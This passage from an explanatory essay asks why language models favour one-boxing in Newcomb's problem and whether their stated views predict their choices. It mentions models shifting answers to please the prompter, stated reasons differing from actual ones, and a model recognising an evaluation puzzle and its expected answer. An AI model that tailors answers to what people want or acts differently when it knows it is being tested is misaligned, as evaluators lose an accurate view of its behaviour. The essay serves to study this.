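Training text is an obvious possible explanation. People who write about Newcomb's problem online are disproportionately LessWrong readers, and a model that had learned from more of their arguments would both understand the theories better and favour one-boxing. Developers who trained their models on Claude's output could have spread the same views further. Nobody outside the companies can check how much of this text each model was trained on, so this explanation remains a guess.

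Models may also give the answer they think someone wants. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to disregard what philosophers think, which shows that a single instruction can change the answer. Deference to experts is still a poor explanation of the trend, because more professional philosophers favour two-boxing than one-boxing, so deferring to them would push models towards CDT.

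Training with several agents could encourage or discourage cooperation, depending on the reward. Suppose the Kimi researchers had graded each answer by the two players' combined points. A cooperator would have scored 1 + q and a defector q, so training would have reinforced cooperation. But CDT also recommends cooperating when the reward is shared, so such training would make models more cooperative without necessarily favoring evidential reasoning.

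The remaining possibility is that stronger reasoners reject CDT because it is wrong. The effect of extra computation is consistent with this, but the model may instead be using the time to recall more of its training data. Anthropic's own example shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Faced with the blackmail letter, Mythos 5 worked through the theories and refused to pay, but it also recognised the problem, named its source paper and noted the expected answer.

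### Do stated views predict choices?

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warned that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Its author's pilot tests suggested that models were less willing to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have a similar structure. This is consistent with the similarity experiments described earlier, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating when the prompt said that the other player was exactly like it.

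An informal test in early 2026 changed the prizes instead. Seven models from different companies all said they would take one box. The tester then reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, so that EDT favours one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Grok calculated that, at 99 percent accuracy, one box was worth about $990 and both were worth about $1,010, but it still took one, so it wasn't choosing by the expected values it had calculated. The tester asked each model only a few times, so the results are weak evidence of how often any of them would make the same choice again.

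The Kimi experiment is better evidence that choices and opinions are connected, because the researchers trained only the choices and the opinions changed too. But a model's opinion still may not predict what it will do when an offer arrives in the middle of other work and isn't identified as a famous puzzle. To find out whether an agent would buy the seller's boxes, a designer would have to disguise the offer as ordinary business and count how often the agent buys.
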